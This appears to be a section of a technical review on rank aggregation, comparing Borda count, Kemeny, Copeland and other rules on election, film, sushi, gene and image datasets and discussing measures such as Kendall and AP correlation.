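If majority preferences have no cycles, they give a complete order that Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule both return, and this order is easy to compare with the Borda count's. A weaker condition is that there is a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every rival head to head.

| Elections | Candidates | Voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA, 1998–2005 (8 elections) | 5 | 14,506 to 20,239 | No cycles |
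| US ranked-choice elections (538) | Varies | Varies | 99.6% have a Condorcet winner |
| Sets of four Netflix films (11.4 million) | 4 | At least 350 | Cycles of any kind in under 0.4% |
| Boehmer and Schaar's samples (6,000) | 15 | 30 | 86% have a Condorcet winner |
| Online polls (22,309) | About 9 | About 33 | 74% have a Condorcet winner |

The US elections and the online polls come from *BallotRank* (2026), which took the polls from a free voting website. The polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged nine choices and 33 ballots.

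The table suggests that cycles are rare in large electorates with few candidates, and that small groups ranking many options more often have no candidate who beats every other. Much of this comes from ties. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two candidates, 30 voters split 15 to 15 about one time in seven, while 18,000 voters tie about once in 170. In 8% of Boehmer and Schaar's elections, some candidate tied at least one rival and lost to none. In only about 6%, every candidate lost to at least one rival.

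Whether an election has a Condorcet winner also depends on the kind of data. Only 37% of the city elections had one, compared with about 96% for the datasets where voters agreed most. Cities with many hospitals tend to be polluted, so it can easily happen that no city beats every other on a majority of indicators.

### Borda count against the majority order

In *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues compared Borda count, majority rule and plurality, which counts only first places, on the eight APA elections. They analysed the ballots under two assumptions: that candidates a voter left out tie for last, which makes the ballot a top-k list, or that the ballot contains no information about them, which makes it an incomplete list. For each election and assumption, they also drew 10,000 random samples of ballots to see how easily the results might have changed.

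Borda count gave the same complete order as majority rule in 15 of the 16 analyses. The exception was 1999 under the first assumption, where it swapped the third and fourth candidates. The majority order there was uncertain, since it appeared in only 60% of the random samples. Plurality matched the majority order in only two analyses, and in 2005 it put a different candidate first.

Theoretical work predicts much less agreement, and Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the difference to its unrealistic assumptions about voters. When they simulated voters who choose at random, Borda count and majority rule agreed on the winner 54% to 68% of the time. With the real ballots, the chance of agreement was above 99% in six elections and at least 89% in the other two.

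How the researchers treated candidates missing from short ballots affected the full rankings more than the choice between Borda count and majority rule did. Switching assumptions changed the majority order in three elections and the Borda order in four. Each change swapped two neighbouring candidates below first place, so the winners stayed the same.

The winner can change as well. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) compared several ways of scoring short ballots on US elections from 2004 to 2023. The choice made no difference in a high proportion of them, but one variant picked the loser of some two-candidate races, including one in San Leandro in 2018. This can happen when a rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none to a candidate the voter leaves out. If 60 voters rank A and then B, and 40 list only B, A gets 120 points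 and B gets 140. A's supporters gave B 60 of those points by honestly ranking B second, and A would have won if they had listed only A.

Voting methods do not always agree in the APA elections either. In 2007, James Bray beat every rival head to head and received the most first-place votes, but the Borda count would have elected someone else.

The agreement is weaker in Boehmer and Schaar's elections. When there was a Condorcet winner, Borda count picked it 88% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time in the two Formula 1 datasets. Plurality also picked the Condorcet winner 88% of the time overall, which surprised Boehmer and Schaar because it ignores everything below first place. Agreement on complete rankings was lower still. Among the six rules they compared, only Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule and Borda count had average Spearman rank correlations above 0.5 with one another.

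These figures are compatible with the APA results, because Boehmer and Schaar's elections have three times as many candidates and 30 voters instead of about 18,000. With so few votes per candidate, many pairwise contests are close, so a small difference between rules can reorder the middle of the list.

### Turning film ratings into elections

Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, built by far the largest of these collections. They treated a set of three films as an election if at least 350 Netflix users had each given the three films different ratings, and counted those users as the voters. To make the search manageable, they split the films into ten groups of 1,777 and searched within each group. They found 14.0 million elections with three films and extended these to 11.4 million with four. Users had a reason to rate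 honestly, because honest ratings improved the recommendations Netflix gave them.

Mattei and colleagues found that Borda count agreed with Copeland's rule about 98% of the time on average. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, so this probably means an average correlation of 0.98, not 98% identical orders. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.5 with three films and to 0.8 with four. An average of 0.98 would then allow the two rules to give different orders in about 4% of the three-film elections and 10% of the four-film ones, rather than 2%. Borda count is still close to the majority order.

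The way the researchers selected voters probably makes the rules agree more. The elections exclude any user who gives two of the films the same rating, because that user has no strict order. If users spread their ratings evenly over the five levels and rated each film independently, about 48% of those who rated three films would have a strict order, and 19% of those who rated four. Mattei and colleagues warn of this selection bias. Only about 0.15% of the possible sets of three films in their ten groups passed the test.

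Dropping these users can reverse a majority. Suppose 600 people give film A five stars and films B and C four stars each, while 400 people give B five stars, A four and C three. A beats B by 600 to 400. But the 600 tied B and C, so they are dropped, and B wins unanimously among the remaining 400.

Keeping tied ratings would avoid this, but the ballots would then contain ties, which make the footrule problem hard under the best-case treatment. Breaking ties at random keeps every user but adds preferences that users didn't express. The method also can't produce strict rankings of more than five films, because the rating scale has only five levels. The Netflix results are therefore weak evidence about combining rankings of 50 or 100 items.

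### Borda count and the footrule on sushi

The sushi rankings need no such conversion because every participant ranked all ten kinds. *Controlling the distance to a Kemeny consensus without computing it* (Jiao, Korba and Sibony, 2016) uses them to test how far a combined ranking can be from a Kemeny ranking.

Their method turns each ranking into a list of 45 numbers, one for each pair of items, with +1 for one order and −1 for the other. It then averages the lists over all the voters. The angle θ between a combined ranking's list and this average shows how well the ranking fits the votes. If θ is less than 90 degrees, no Kemeny ranking can differ from the combined ranking on more than

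45 × (1 − cos²θ)

pairs, rounded down. For Borda count, cos θ is 0.820, so the limit is 14 pairs out of 45.

| Rule | cos θ | Most pairs on which a Kemeny ranking can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland's rule | 0.822 | 14 |
| QuickSort, a pivoting method | 0.822 | 14 |
| Borda count | 0.820 | 14 |
| Plackett-Luce model | 0.80 | 15 |
| Counting places in the top two | 0.745 | 20 |
| Counting first places | 0.710 | 22 |
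| One ballot picked at random | 0.383 | about 35 |

A limit of 14 pairs is loose, since it would allow a Kendall correlation as low as 0.38 between the Borda ranking and a Kemeny ranking. The limit depends on how much the voters disagree as well as on the rule. Copeland's ranking also has a limit of 14, but if the sushi majorities contain no cycle, it is the Kemeny ranking and its true distance is zero.

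The cosines are more informative because they are proportional to the average Kendall correlation with the voters. Multiplying a cosine by the average cosine of the ballots themselves, about 0.38, gives that correlation. Both rules have an average correlation of about 0.31 with the voters, and Borda count's is less than half a percent below that of Copeland's rule. For two people picked at random, the correlation is about 0.15, close to the level of the national happiness indicators.

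Even a nearly optimal ranking therefore describes individual tastes poorly. For a typical person, it orders only about two pairs correctly for every one it gets wrong. Borda count and Copeland's rule do perform almost equally well, but at finding the best summary of a population that doesn't agree very much.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) also used the sushi data. It compared the footrule with Borda count and three ways of fitting the Plackett-Luce model, scoring each result by its Kendall correlation with the voters' rankings. Most of the methods performed about equally, but the footrule did worse. For shortened rankings the paper switched to scaled footrule aggregation (SFO), which tends to place the items on short lists too low. Scoring by Kendall correlation also puts the footrule at a disadvantage.

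### The footrule on films and football players

The footrule looks much better in experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, who tested their 2026 method for combining rankings under quotas. One dataset contains seven MovieLens users' rankings of 268 films in eight genres. The other contains 25 experts' rankings of American football players, grouped into two conferences, for each of 16 weeks in 2019. The quotas required each group's share of the top places to match its share of all the items, apart from rounding.

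The table shows how much higher or lower the new method's total distance was than that of two existing methods. One uses Kendall distance, and the other adjusts each input ranking to meet the quotas and returns the best adjusted ranking.

| Total distance | Data | Against the Kendall-based method | Against the best adjusted ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footrule | Films | 5–11% lower | 13–15% lower |
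| Footrule | Football | 1–2% lower | 5–10% lower |
| Kendall | Films | Within 2%, sometimes lower | About 8–10% lower |
| Kendall | Football | Up to 2% higher | 4–10% lower |

The new method's footrule total was also within 3% of the true optimum on the films and within 1% on the football players. On these data, a user who cares mainly about Kendall distance loses very little by optimizing the footrule, far less than the worst-case factor of 4 that applies with quotas. A user who cares about the footrule would lose more by choosing the Kendall-based method, at least on the films.

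The gap to a true Kemeny ranking with quotas may be larger than 2%, because the Kendall-based method is an approximation, guaranteed only to give a total at most 18/7 times the smallest possible. The quotas also restrict which rankings either method can choose, which could bring their results closer together or push them apart. The sample is also small, with only seven users.

The film rankings have the same problem as the Netflix ones. MovieLens users rate films in stars, with at most ten levels, so at least 27 of the 268 films must share a rating. Even if a user spreads the films evenly over all ten levels, about a tenth of the pairs are tied, and converting the ratings to a full ranking puts those pairs in an order the user never gave. A 2% difference between two methods is small compared with the number of preferences the conversion added.

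### Agreement without a right answer

None of these datasets contains a correct order of sushi, films or candidates, so researchers who want to measure accuracy have to choose a standard, and the choice often favours a particular rule. Mattei and colleagues treated the Copeland order as the "ground truth" for the Netflix elections, partly because many people consider it the fairest. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) instead ran Borda count on all 5,000 sushi rankings, used the result as the truth, and tested whether three methods could recover the top items from small samples. This test favours Borda-based methods. *Data-driven Rank Breaking* used a set of 100 jokes and treated the Plackett-Luce model's estimates from all the rankings as correct.

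In the 1999 APA election, under the first assumption about missing candidates, Borda count and majority rule order the third and fourth candidates differently, so each method makes a mistake when scored against the other's order. The ballots don't identify the better candidate. Only tasks with known answers, such as asking a crowd to order pictures by the number of dots, can show which method is more accurate.

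If Borda count and Kemeny's rule give almost the same order, as they seem to on the sushi data, a researcher can use the faster one, and a critic cannot easily blame the result on the choice of rule. But the rules could agree because they all use the same flawed data, such as data from a survey that reached the wrong people or from a conversion to rankings that dropped everyone with tied ratings.

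Regenwetter and colleagues prove that, as a sample grows, the order from any points-based rule approaches that rule's order for the whole population, unless candidates are exactly tied in that population. The same is true of majority rule. A larger survey therefore makes each rule's result more stable, but it does not remove the difference between two rules that produce different orders for the population.

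## Large comparisons of methods on mixed collections of rankings

A method that works well on ballots may do badly on search results or gene lists, and a study of one kind of data can't show this. In *Rank aggregation with ties*, Brancotte, Yang and colleagues (2015) noted that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about which algorithms work best, and were hard to compare because they used different datasets and measures. Several groups, starting with theirs, have each tested many methods on many datasets.

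### Rankings with ties

Most earlier studies had ignored ties, so Brancotte and colleagues focused their tests on them. They collected 319 biomedical datasets and 172 from Formula 1, skiing and web search, and generated 18,800 artificial ones, most of them with rankings drawn uniformly at random. They scored each method by its total Kendall distance with a tie penalty. They also wrote the first program that finds the best ranking with ties exactly, which let them measure how far each method's total was above the minimum.

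Four rankings of five items show how such a score works:

- c, d and e tied, then a and b tied
- b, d, c, then a and e tied
- b, then d and e tied, then c, a
- a, then b and e tied, then c and d tied

If each pair tied in only one ranking adds half a point, the third ranking is the best possible summary, with a total of 12. Borda count gives average positions of 2.25 for b, 2.75 for d, 2.875 for e, 3.375 for c and 3.75 for a, so its order is b, d, e, c, a. Its total is 13, a gap of about 8%. The gap comes entirely from separating d and e, which two rankings tie and the other two put in opposite orders. No ranking without ties can total less than 13, so a rule that never produces ties can't reach a gap of zero.

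A local search called BioConsert came closest to the optimum on most of the datasets. It can move an item into an existing tied group or to a place of its own, so it can create and break ties. Borda count produces a tie only when two items have exactly the same average.

Brancotte and colleagues prepared incomplete lists in two ways. Projection keeps only the items that appear in every ranking, and unification adds the missing items to the end of each ranking as one tied group. On the 2001 search results of Dwork and colleagues, projection would leave fewer than two of the 423 pages per query. Unification would keep them all, but about 58% of the pairs on each engine's list would be ties created by unification.

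Those added ties can change which ranking is best. Suppose only one of seven engines lists pages x and y, and it ranks x above y. After unification, the other six engines tie them. Ranking x above y then adds a penalty of 6 × 0.5 = 3, while tying them adds only 0.5, so the best combined ranking ties the two pages even though the only engine that compared them preferred x. Under the induced distance of 2001, which skips pages an engine omits, ranking x above y adds no penalty.

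### Images, films, genes and universities

*A Survey on Rank Aggregation* compares 27 methods on a wider range of data, using seven public datasets. Four of the datasets come from person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. The other three cover film recommendations, genes linked to non-small cell lung cancer (NSCLC) and the 2022 world university rankings (WUR).

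The scores differ by field. Rank@1 is the percentage of queries for which the top result is correct, and mAP (mean average precision) is higher when all the correct results are near the top. Recall@400 is the percentage of known cancer genes that appear among the first 400 genes in the ranking. For universities, the survey uses two measures called normality and impartiality, and lower is better on both. The table gives Borda count's place among the 20 methods that need no labelled examples. Methods with equal scores share a place.

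| Data | Measures | Borda count | Best of the 20 | Borda count's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market1501 (images) | Rank@1, mAP | 96.67, 92.88 | 96.88, 94.74 | 4th, 14th |
| DukeMTMC-reID (images) | Rank@1, mAP | 92.06, 85.68 | 92.46, 89.09 | 10th, 12th |
| CUHK03 detected (images) | Rank@1, mAP | 83.00, 81.06 | 85.29, 84.40 | 13th, 14th |
| CUHK03 labeled (images) | Rank@1, mAP | 86.36, 84.35 | 88.00, 86.91 | 10th, 13th |
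| MovieLens 1M (films) | Rank@1, mAP@10 | 40.20, 12.77 | 40.22, 13.04 | 2nd, 2nd |
| NSCLC (genes) | Recall@400, @800 | 10.14, 20.29 | 18.84, 30.43 | 7th, 6th |
| WUR 2022 (universities) | Normality, impartiality | 98.95, 1.84 | 78.97, 1.41 | 13th, 2nd |

The survey includes Borda count among the methods that perform well on all seven datasets. That is fair in that it never fails badly, but on the image data it ranks in the middle of the methods or lower on seven of the eight measures. The gaps are small, though, at most 2.3 points on Rank@1 and 3.4 on mAP.

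How a method compares with the others also depends heavily on the measure. On the university data, CombMIN, which keeps only each item's lowest score from any input ranking, is the best of the 20 methods on impartiality and the worst on normality.

CombSUM, like Borda count, adds up points for position. The two methods have identical scores to the second decimal place on all four image datasets, but on the MovieLens film data, CombSUM finds the right first film for 22.5% of users and Borda count for 40.2%. When every list ranks the same items, two rules that add up evenly spaced points must give the same order, so the difference on MovieLens probably comes from how each rule handles lists of different lengths and missing films. That choice matters more than several sophisticated ones, such as learning from labelled data how much weight to give each input ranking. A version of Borda count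 that does this also scores only 22.5%.

MC4, the random-walk rule, has the highest Rank@1 of the 20 methods on two of the image datasets, tied with one other method on DukeMTMC-reID. On films its Rank@1 falls to 9.4%, and the scores of the other Markov chain rules also fall. The survey attributes this to noise in the input rankings. This is plausible, since the walk follows a majority however narrow it is, but the survey has no experiment that varies only the noise.

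Every recall figure in the gene results is a multiple of 1/69, which suggests that recall was measured against a list of 69 known cancer genes. If so, Borda count found 7 of them in its first 400 genes, and sorting by median position, the best method, found 13. A difference of six genes in one dataset is weak evidence for preferring medians.

### Gene lists of uneven quality

Because known answers are scarce, a larger study of gene lists used simulated data. Wang, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic comparison of ranking aggregation methods for gene lists in experimental results*, tested 18 methods and their variants on 20,000 artificial genes (about the number in the human genome), 1,000 of which truly matter.

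For each simulated list, the program adds random noise to every gene's true importance, sorts the genes and keeps only the top of the list. A setting D controls how much the noise level varies between lists. At D = 0.1, most lists have noise within a factor of about 1.4 of the typical level. At D = 3, the factor is nearly 6. The score is the share of the 1,000 true genes that a method puts in its own top 1,000, averaged over 100 repeats.

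Many real experiments report a set of genes without ranking them. The researchers adapted the Borda rules by giving every gene in such a set the same rank, half the length of the list. Including the unranked sets substantially raised accuracy for the best methods that could use them, so discarding them wastes information.

MAIC (meta-analysis by information content), which estimates the quality of each list and weights it accordingly, usually performed best. When the lists were of similar quality, the much simpler rMixGEO matched it. rMixGEO is often described as a Borda method, but it sorts genes by the geometric mean of their positions instead of the ordinary average. The geometric mean favors genes with a single excellent position. For example, a gene ranked 1st on one list and 100th on another has an ordinary average of 50.5 and a geometric mean of 10, so rMixGEO puts it ahead of a gene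 ranked 40th on both lists, while Borda count puts it behind.

Borda count in the strict sense appears once in the study's flowchart of recommended methods, for many ranked lists of similar quality. It is in the top group there with the geometric rule, MAIC, a Bayesian method called BiG and the Markov chain rule MC3. With only a few lists, the geometric rule remains in the top group but Borda count does not. As the lists become more unequal in quality, both averages perform worse than methods that model quality.

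Two features of the study favour MAIC. Four of the authors invented or helped develop it, which they declare. They also based their simulation on one from earlier research on MAIC. That simulation gives each list its own noise level, which is the situation that methods estimating list quality are built for. MAIC also did best on the real SARS-CoV-2 data, where the researchers combined 32 lists published up to 9 July 2020 and checked the result against lists published between then and 25 November. This is a more independent test, although later lists from similar experiments could share the earlier ones' biases. The real cancer and bacterial data each came from fewer than ten sources, and Wang, Law and colleagues treat those results as noisy.

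### Predicted rankings with missing positions

Machine-learning systems that predict a ranking for each new case also use rank aggregation. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, trained the same decision tree each time and changed only the last step, which turns the tree's estimates for pairs of items into a ranking with ties. They compared eight methods on 17 datasets and randomly deleted 0%, 30% or 60% of the positions in the training data.

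The established method, bucket pivot, is a pivoting method that can also leave items tied with the chosen one. Borda count almost never produces ties, so it needed a change to compete with bucket pivot. The researchers added a threshold β, and items whose scores differ by no more than β go into the same tied group. In the five-item example, a β between 0.125 and 0.375 ties only d and e, which gives the best possible ranking.

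The table gives each method's average place among the eight, where 1 is best.

| Method | Nothing missing | 30% missing | 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket pivot | 1.53 | 2.09 | 2.88 |
| Borda count with threshold | 2.03 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Copeland's rule with threshold | 2.68 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| MC3 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 4.26 |
| MC4 | 6.59 | 7.06 | 6.59 |

Borda count overtook bucket pivot once positions were missing, and beat it on 14 of 17 datasets when 60% were missing. It also took about half as long to train on most datasets. Borda count is probably more resilient because each score averages all of an item's comparisons, so errors in individual estimates tend to cancel. Bucket pivot places an item by comparing it with one other item, so a single bad estimate can put the item in the wrong group.

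The paper concludes that the simple rules "consistently outperform" the established method when information is incomplete, but its own significance tests don't separate the top three methods at any level of missing data. Borda count's 14 wins out of 17 at 60% missing data would be unusual if the two methods were equally good, so its advantage there is probably real. But the researchers chose β = 0.9 because it gave the best average on the 15 synthetic datasets, which then made up most of the test.

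On the two real datasets, they predicted β from features of the data. The score is τ_X, a version of Kendall correlation for rankings with ties. On the algae data, Borda count beat bucket pivot at all three levels of missing data. On the film data, it lost at all three, scoring 0.373 to bucket pivot's 0.433 with 60% missing.

On the film data, Copeland's rule with its best possible β scored 0.443 at every level of missing data, and no method scored higher. The score may have stayed constant because the output was always a tie among all the items, which is what Copeland's rule produces once β reaches 0.5. Under τ_X, such an output scores exactly the share of pairs that are tied in the true ranking. If so, no method on the film data beat a ranking that contains no preferences.

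τ_X also helps explain the poor results of the Markov chain rules. MC4 tends to produce one clear top group and a few large groups below it, while the other three produce too many groups when there are many items. A method can order items sensibly and still lose points because it has the wrong number of ties.

### Measuring the gap from the true optimum

A method's total Kendall distance means little without the smallest possible total for comparison. Finding that minimum requires computing a Kemeny ranking, which is NP-hard. Recent solvers can still do this for many instances by fixing the order of most pairs of items before starting the slow search.

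Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, use a test that proves x is above y in every Kemeny ranking. Suppose a Kemeny ranking had y above x with items in between. Moving x to just above y would gain the majority's margin for x over y and lose at most the margins by which voters prefer the in-between items to x. If the gain is larger than the greatest possible loss, the ranking was not optimal. Moving y to just below x gives a similar test, and they combine the two with whatever weights make the test strongest. Each settled pair limits which items could lie between other pairs, so repeating the test settles more pairs.

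In the five-voter example, voters prefer a to b by 3 to 2, a margin of 1. Only c could lie between them, and moving a above c loses nothing because voters also prefer a to c. The test therefore puts a above b.

The paper's example has eight candidates and four voters. The test splits the candidates into groups of four, two, one and one, which must appear in that order, cutting the possible rankings from 40,320 to 48. A relaxed version, which looks for only one Kemeny ranking instead of all of them, determines the order of all 28 pairs of candidates.

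For larger problems, a general-purpose integer programming solver settles the remaining pairs. It uses one yes-or-no variable for each pair and two rules against cycles for each set of three items, one for each direction a cycle could run. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs and about 332 million such rules, so each pair settled beforehand makes the problem smaller. Phung and Hamel report solving instances with up to a thousand candidates. They warn that commercial solvers can return slightly suboptimal answers because of rounding, whereas their own tests use only whole numbers.

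Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, then added faster methods that do not guarantee an exact answer. One greedily decides the order of extra pairs, splits the candidates into ordered blocks and solves each small block exactly. If a block is still too large, it orders the candidates in that block randomly. Its result was optimal on a significant share of the instances they tested.

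The same paper includes a proof that Copeland's rule produces a ranking whose total Kendall distance is at most four times the minimum, a bound that had previously rested on an unpublished proof.

1. Count each item's failures to win a majority contest. Sorting by this count gives Copeland's ranking, and no other ranking's positions are closer to the counts.
2. The footrule distance from Copeland's ranking to the ballots is therefore at most twice the distance from the counts to the ballots.
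3. The distance from the counts to a ballot is at most the number of disagreements between that ballot and the majority choices, with each pair counted once from each item's side.
4. No ranking disagrees with the ballots less than the majority choices do. The counts are therefore at most twice the Kemeny total from the ballots, and Copeland's ranking at most four times.

A gap measured against a near-exact ranking understates the true gap if that ranking is not optimal. If the reference total is 1% above the minimum and Borda count is 5% above the reference, Borda count's true gap is about 6%. Studies should therefore say whether their reference ranking is known to be optimal.

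Even an exact optimum may not identify a single winner. In the eight-candidate example, some Kemeny rankings begin with candidate 2 and others with candidate 3, so two methods could both have a gap of zero and elect different candidates. The solvers are also still far from handling problems as large as the gene simulation, where 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs.

### Borda count across the studies

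| Data | Score | Borda count's result |
|---|---|---|
| Image matching | Correct matches near the top | 4th to 14th of 20 |
| Film recommendations | Correct films near the top | 2nd of 20 |
| Simulated gene lists | True genes in the top 1,000 | In the top group only with many ranked lists of similar quality |
| Predicted rankings, nothing missing | Tie-aware Kendall correlation | 2nd of 8, with an added threshold |
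| Predicted rankings, 30% or 60% missing | Tie-aware Kendall correlation | 1st of 8, with the same threshold |

Across the studies, Borda count is rarely the best method but rarely does very badly. This fits the 104-algorithm comparison by Ali and Meila, who recommend it when the input rankings agree strongly. The results also suggest that Borda count does worse than other methods when some input rankings are much worse than others, as in the gene simulation, because it gives them all the same weight. The image data are weaker evidence for this. Two methods that give more weight to rankings resembling the others, HPA and DIBRA, beat Borda count on mAP on all four datasets, but so did an unweighted method that the survey calls Mean.

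The two kinds of missing data explain part of the conflict over incomplete rankings. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs deleted positions at random, so a missing item was no more likely to be bad than a listed one, and averaging worked well. Search engines and gene studies leave out the items at the bottom, so the method for combining their rankings must include a way to set how far down missing items go. On the film recommendations, a choice of this sort probably explains the gap between 40% and 22%.

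MC4's results show how much the choice of score can matter. MC4 beat Borda count on the 2001 search results, where the score ignored missing pages, and on all four image datasets, where only the positions of the correct images count. It lost badly on predicted rankings, where the score penalizes a wrong number of ties. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs tuned tie thresholds there only for Borda count and Copeland's rule, so their comparison doesn't separate the merit of a rule from the merit of the tie-making step added to it. MC4 might have placed higher with similar tuning.

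## What Kendall correlation measures and what it leaves out

Whether MC4 beat Borda count depended on the score, so the score deserves as much scrutiny as the rule. Desarkar, Sarkar and Mitra, in *Preference Relations Based Unsupervised Rank Aggregation for Metasearch*, note that researchers generally use Kendall distance when they have no outside answer to check against. Kendall correlation is a rescaled version of this distance. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, write it as 2p − 1, where p is the probability that two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of items in the same order.

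In the five-voter example, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. The Kemeny ranking a, b, c has an average correlation of 0.47 with the ballots, so it agrees with a random voter on a random pair 73% of the time. The Borda ranking b, a, c has an average correlation of 0.33 and agrees 67% of the time.

### Kemeny's rule wins by definition

A Kemeny ranking always has the highest possible average Kendall correlation with the ballots, so Borda count can't score higher than Kemeny's rule in an experiment that uses this measure. The measure also favors methods that search for rankings with fewer pairwise disagreements, such as local search.

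Spearman's rank correlation also favours Borda count, because it depends on the squared differences in position. For three items it equals 1 minus a quarter of the sum of those squared differences, so the Borda ranking has an average correlation of 0.50 with the five voters' rankings, while the Kemeny ranking averages 0.40. Kendall correlation puts the two rules in the opposite order on the same ballots.

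The score is still useful for measuring how close a fast method comes to Kemeny's rule, as Ali and Meila did with their 2.5% figure for Borda count. But that figure measures quality only for someone who already wants a Kemeny ranking.

### Mistakes at the top and at the bottom

Suppose a list of ten items is correct except that the first two items are swapped. One pair out of 45 is in the wrong order, so the Kendall correlation with the correct list is 1 − 2/45 = 0.956. Swapping the last two items instead also gives 0.956. A voter choosing a winner, or a reader who opens only the first search result, would care much more about the swap at the top.

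The longer the list, the less the order of the top ten items affects Kendall correlation. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, and only 45 of them are within the top ten. Completely reversing the top ten therefore lowers the correlation by less than 0.02.

Yilmaz and colleagues found this in results from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which tests search systems against human judgements of relevance. Judging documents is expensive, so researchers look for ways to rank the systems with fewer judgements. One method is to judge only the first document that each system returns. On the 1999 conference's data, this ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.733 with the ranking from the full judgements. The correlation was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, which means that the method put most pairs of the best systems in the wrong order.

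Yilmaz and colleagues propose average-precision (AP) correlation, which compares each item only with the items above it. It treats one list as the reference and tests the other against it:

τ_ap = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summing over places i = 2 to n.

Here C(i) is the number of items above place i in the tested list that the reference also puts above the item at place i. Each place contributes the share of correct comparisons with the items above it. One wrong comparison therefore lowers the sum by a whole term at place 2, but by only one-ninth of a term at place 10.

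For the list of ten with places 1 and 2 swapped, the term for place 2 is 0 and the other eight terms are 1, so the AP correlation is (2/9) × 8 − 1 = 0.778. With places 9 and 10 swapped, the first eight terms are 1 and the last is 8/9, so the AP correlation is (2/9) × 8.889 − 1 = 0.975.

When errors are spread evenly over the list, AP correlation equals Kendall correlation on average, which makes the two easy to compare. In the TREC example, AP correlation was 0.609, well below Kendall's 0.733, because the errors were concentrated at the top. For a shuffled list with the same Kendall correlation but with errors spread throughout, AP correlation was 0.736.

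One weakness of AP correlation is that it doesn't reflect how far the true best item falls when the other items stay in order. With ten items, it is 0.778 whether the best item falls to second place or to tenth, because the fallen item's own term is 0 in both cases and all the other terms are unaffected. Kendall correlation is 0.956 for the fall to second and 0.6 for the fall to tenth. AP correlation also depends on which list is the reference. If the two lists exchange roles in the fall to tenth, it drops from 0.778 to 0.371. When neither list is a natural reference, Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two directions, which gives 0.575 here.

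A low Kendall correlation can also hide close agreement at the top of two rankings. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked about four million English Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. Counting incoming links and running PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important pages, produced nearly the same top 20, with the United States first in both. The Kendall correlation between the full rankings was only 0.75, because the measures disagree about the many obscure pages. Among pages with one or two incoming links, it was 0.31.

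The highest correlation in the comparison, 0.92, was between harmonic centrality and closeness, whose top pages are completely different. Harmonic centrality's top 20 includes the United States, France and World War II. Closeness gives very high scores to nearly isolated pages, and its top 20 includes several lists of members of parliament. The two measures agree almost exactly on 89% of the pages, and closeness misplaces the rest. Researchers often treat two rankings with a correlation of 0.9 as equivalent, and these two would meet that standard.

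### A ceiling set by the voters

When voters disagree, no combined ranking can agree with all of them. In the five-voter example, every possible ranking has an average correlation with the ballots of between −0.47 and 0.47. The range is symmetric because reversing a ranking changes the sign of its correlation with every ballot.

The range of possible averages can be very narrow. If three voters rank three items abc, bca and cab, every possible ranking has an average correlation with them of either 0.11 or −0.11. An average of 0.31 would be poor if the voters agreed closely, but on the sushi data it is probably close to the best possible. A difference between the averages from two datasets therefore reflects the voters more than the methods.

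Very different rankings can also tie for the highest average Kendall correlation. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, give an example with four voters. Two rank (a, b, c), one ranks (c, b, a) and one ranks (b, c, a). The rankings (a, b, c), (b, a, c) and (b, c, a) all have a total Kendall distance of 5, the smallest possible, and an average correlation of 0.17. They tie even though one puts a first and another puts it last.

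### Who bears the disagreement

An average can be high because every voter is fairly content, or because most are very content and a few are ignored. The Squared Kemeny rule distinguishes these cases by squaring each voter's distance from the combined ranking, so one voter at distance 8 adds as much to the total as sixteen voters at distance 2.

Lederer and colleagues give a profile that is equivalent to these ten voters.

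| Voters | Ballot | Distance to b, c, a, d, e | Distance to b, c, d, e, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c, d, e | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | b, c, a, d, e | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | b, c, d, e, a | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | e, d, c, b, a | 8 | 6 |
| Average | | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Kemeny's rule chooses b, c, a, d, e, which has an average correlation of 0.36 with the ballots. The Squared Kemeny rule chooses b, c, d, e, a, which averages 0.28 and so would look like a mistake to anyone who considers only the average. But the three voters in the last group disagree with the Squared Kemeny ranking on six of the ten pairs instead of eight, which raises their correlation from −0.6 to −0.2.

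The Squared Kemeny rule has its own drawbacks in this example. Six voters in ten prefer a to e, and a has the third-best average position, yet the rule puts a last. Borda count, which ranks by average position, gives the same order as Kemeny's rule here, so the Squared Kemeny rule isn't just another way to rank by average position. The squared rule can also give a careless or dishonest voter more influence, because a ballot far from all the others has the largest squared distance.

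Lederer and colleagues argue that the squared rule suits cases where every input should count in proportion to its weight. They ranked 25 cities by income per person (weight 40%), air quality (30%) and sunshine (30%). The top five under Kemeny's rule were the five richest cities, including Dublin and Zurich, two of the five least sunny. The squared rule replaced Zurich and Dublin with Toronto and Dubai. With two input rankings, the squared rule divides the disputed pairs in proportion to the weights. If two rankings of hotels differ on ten pairs and have weights of 70% and 30%, the result agrees with the first on seven pairs and with the second on three. Kemeny's rule returns the first ranking unchanged.

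In simulations with 50 voters and eight items, Lederer and colleagues also measured how far each rule's output was from its unhappiest voters. The squared rule did better on average for any group smaller than about 80% of the voters, while Kemeny's rule did slightly better on the whole electorate.

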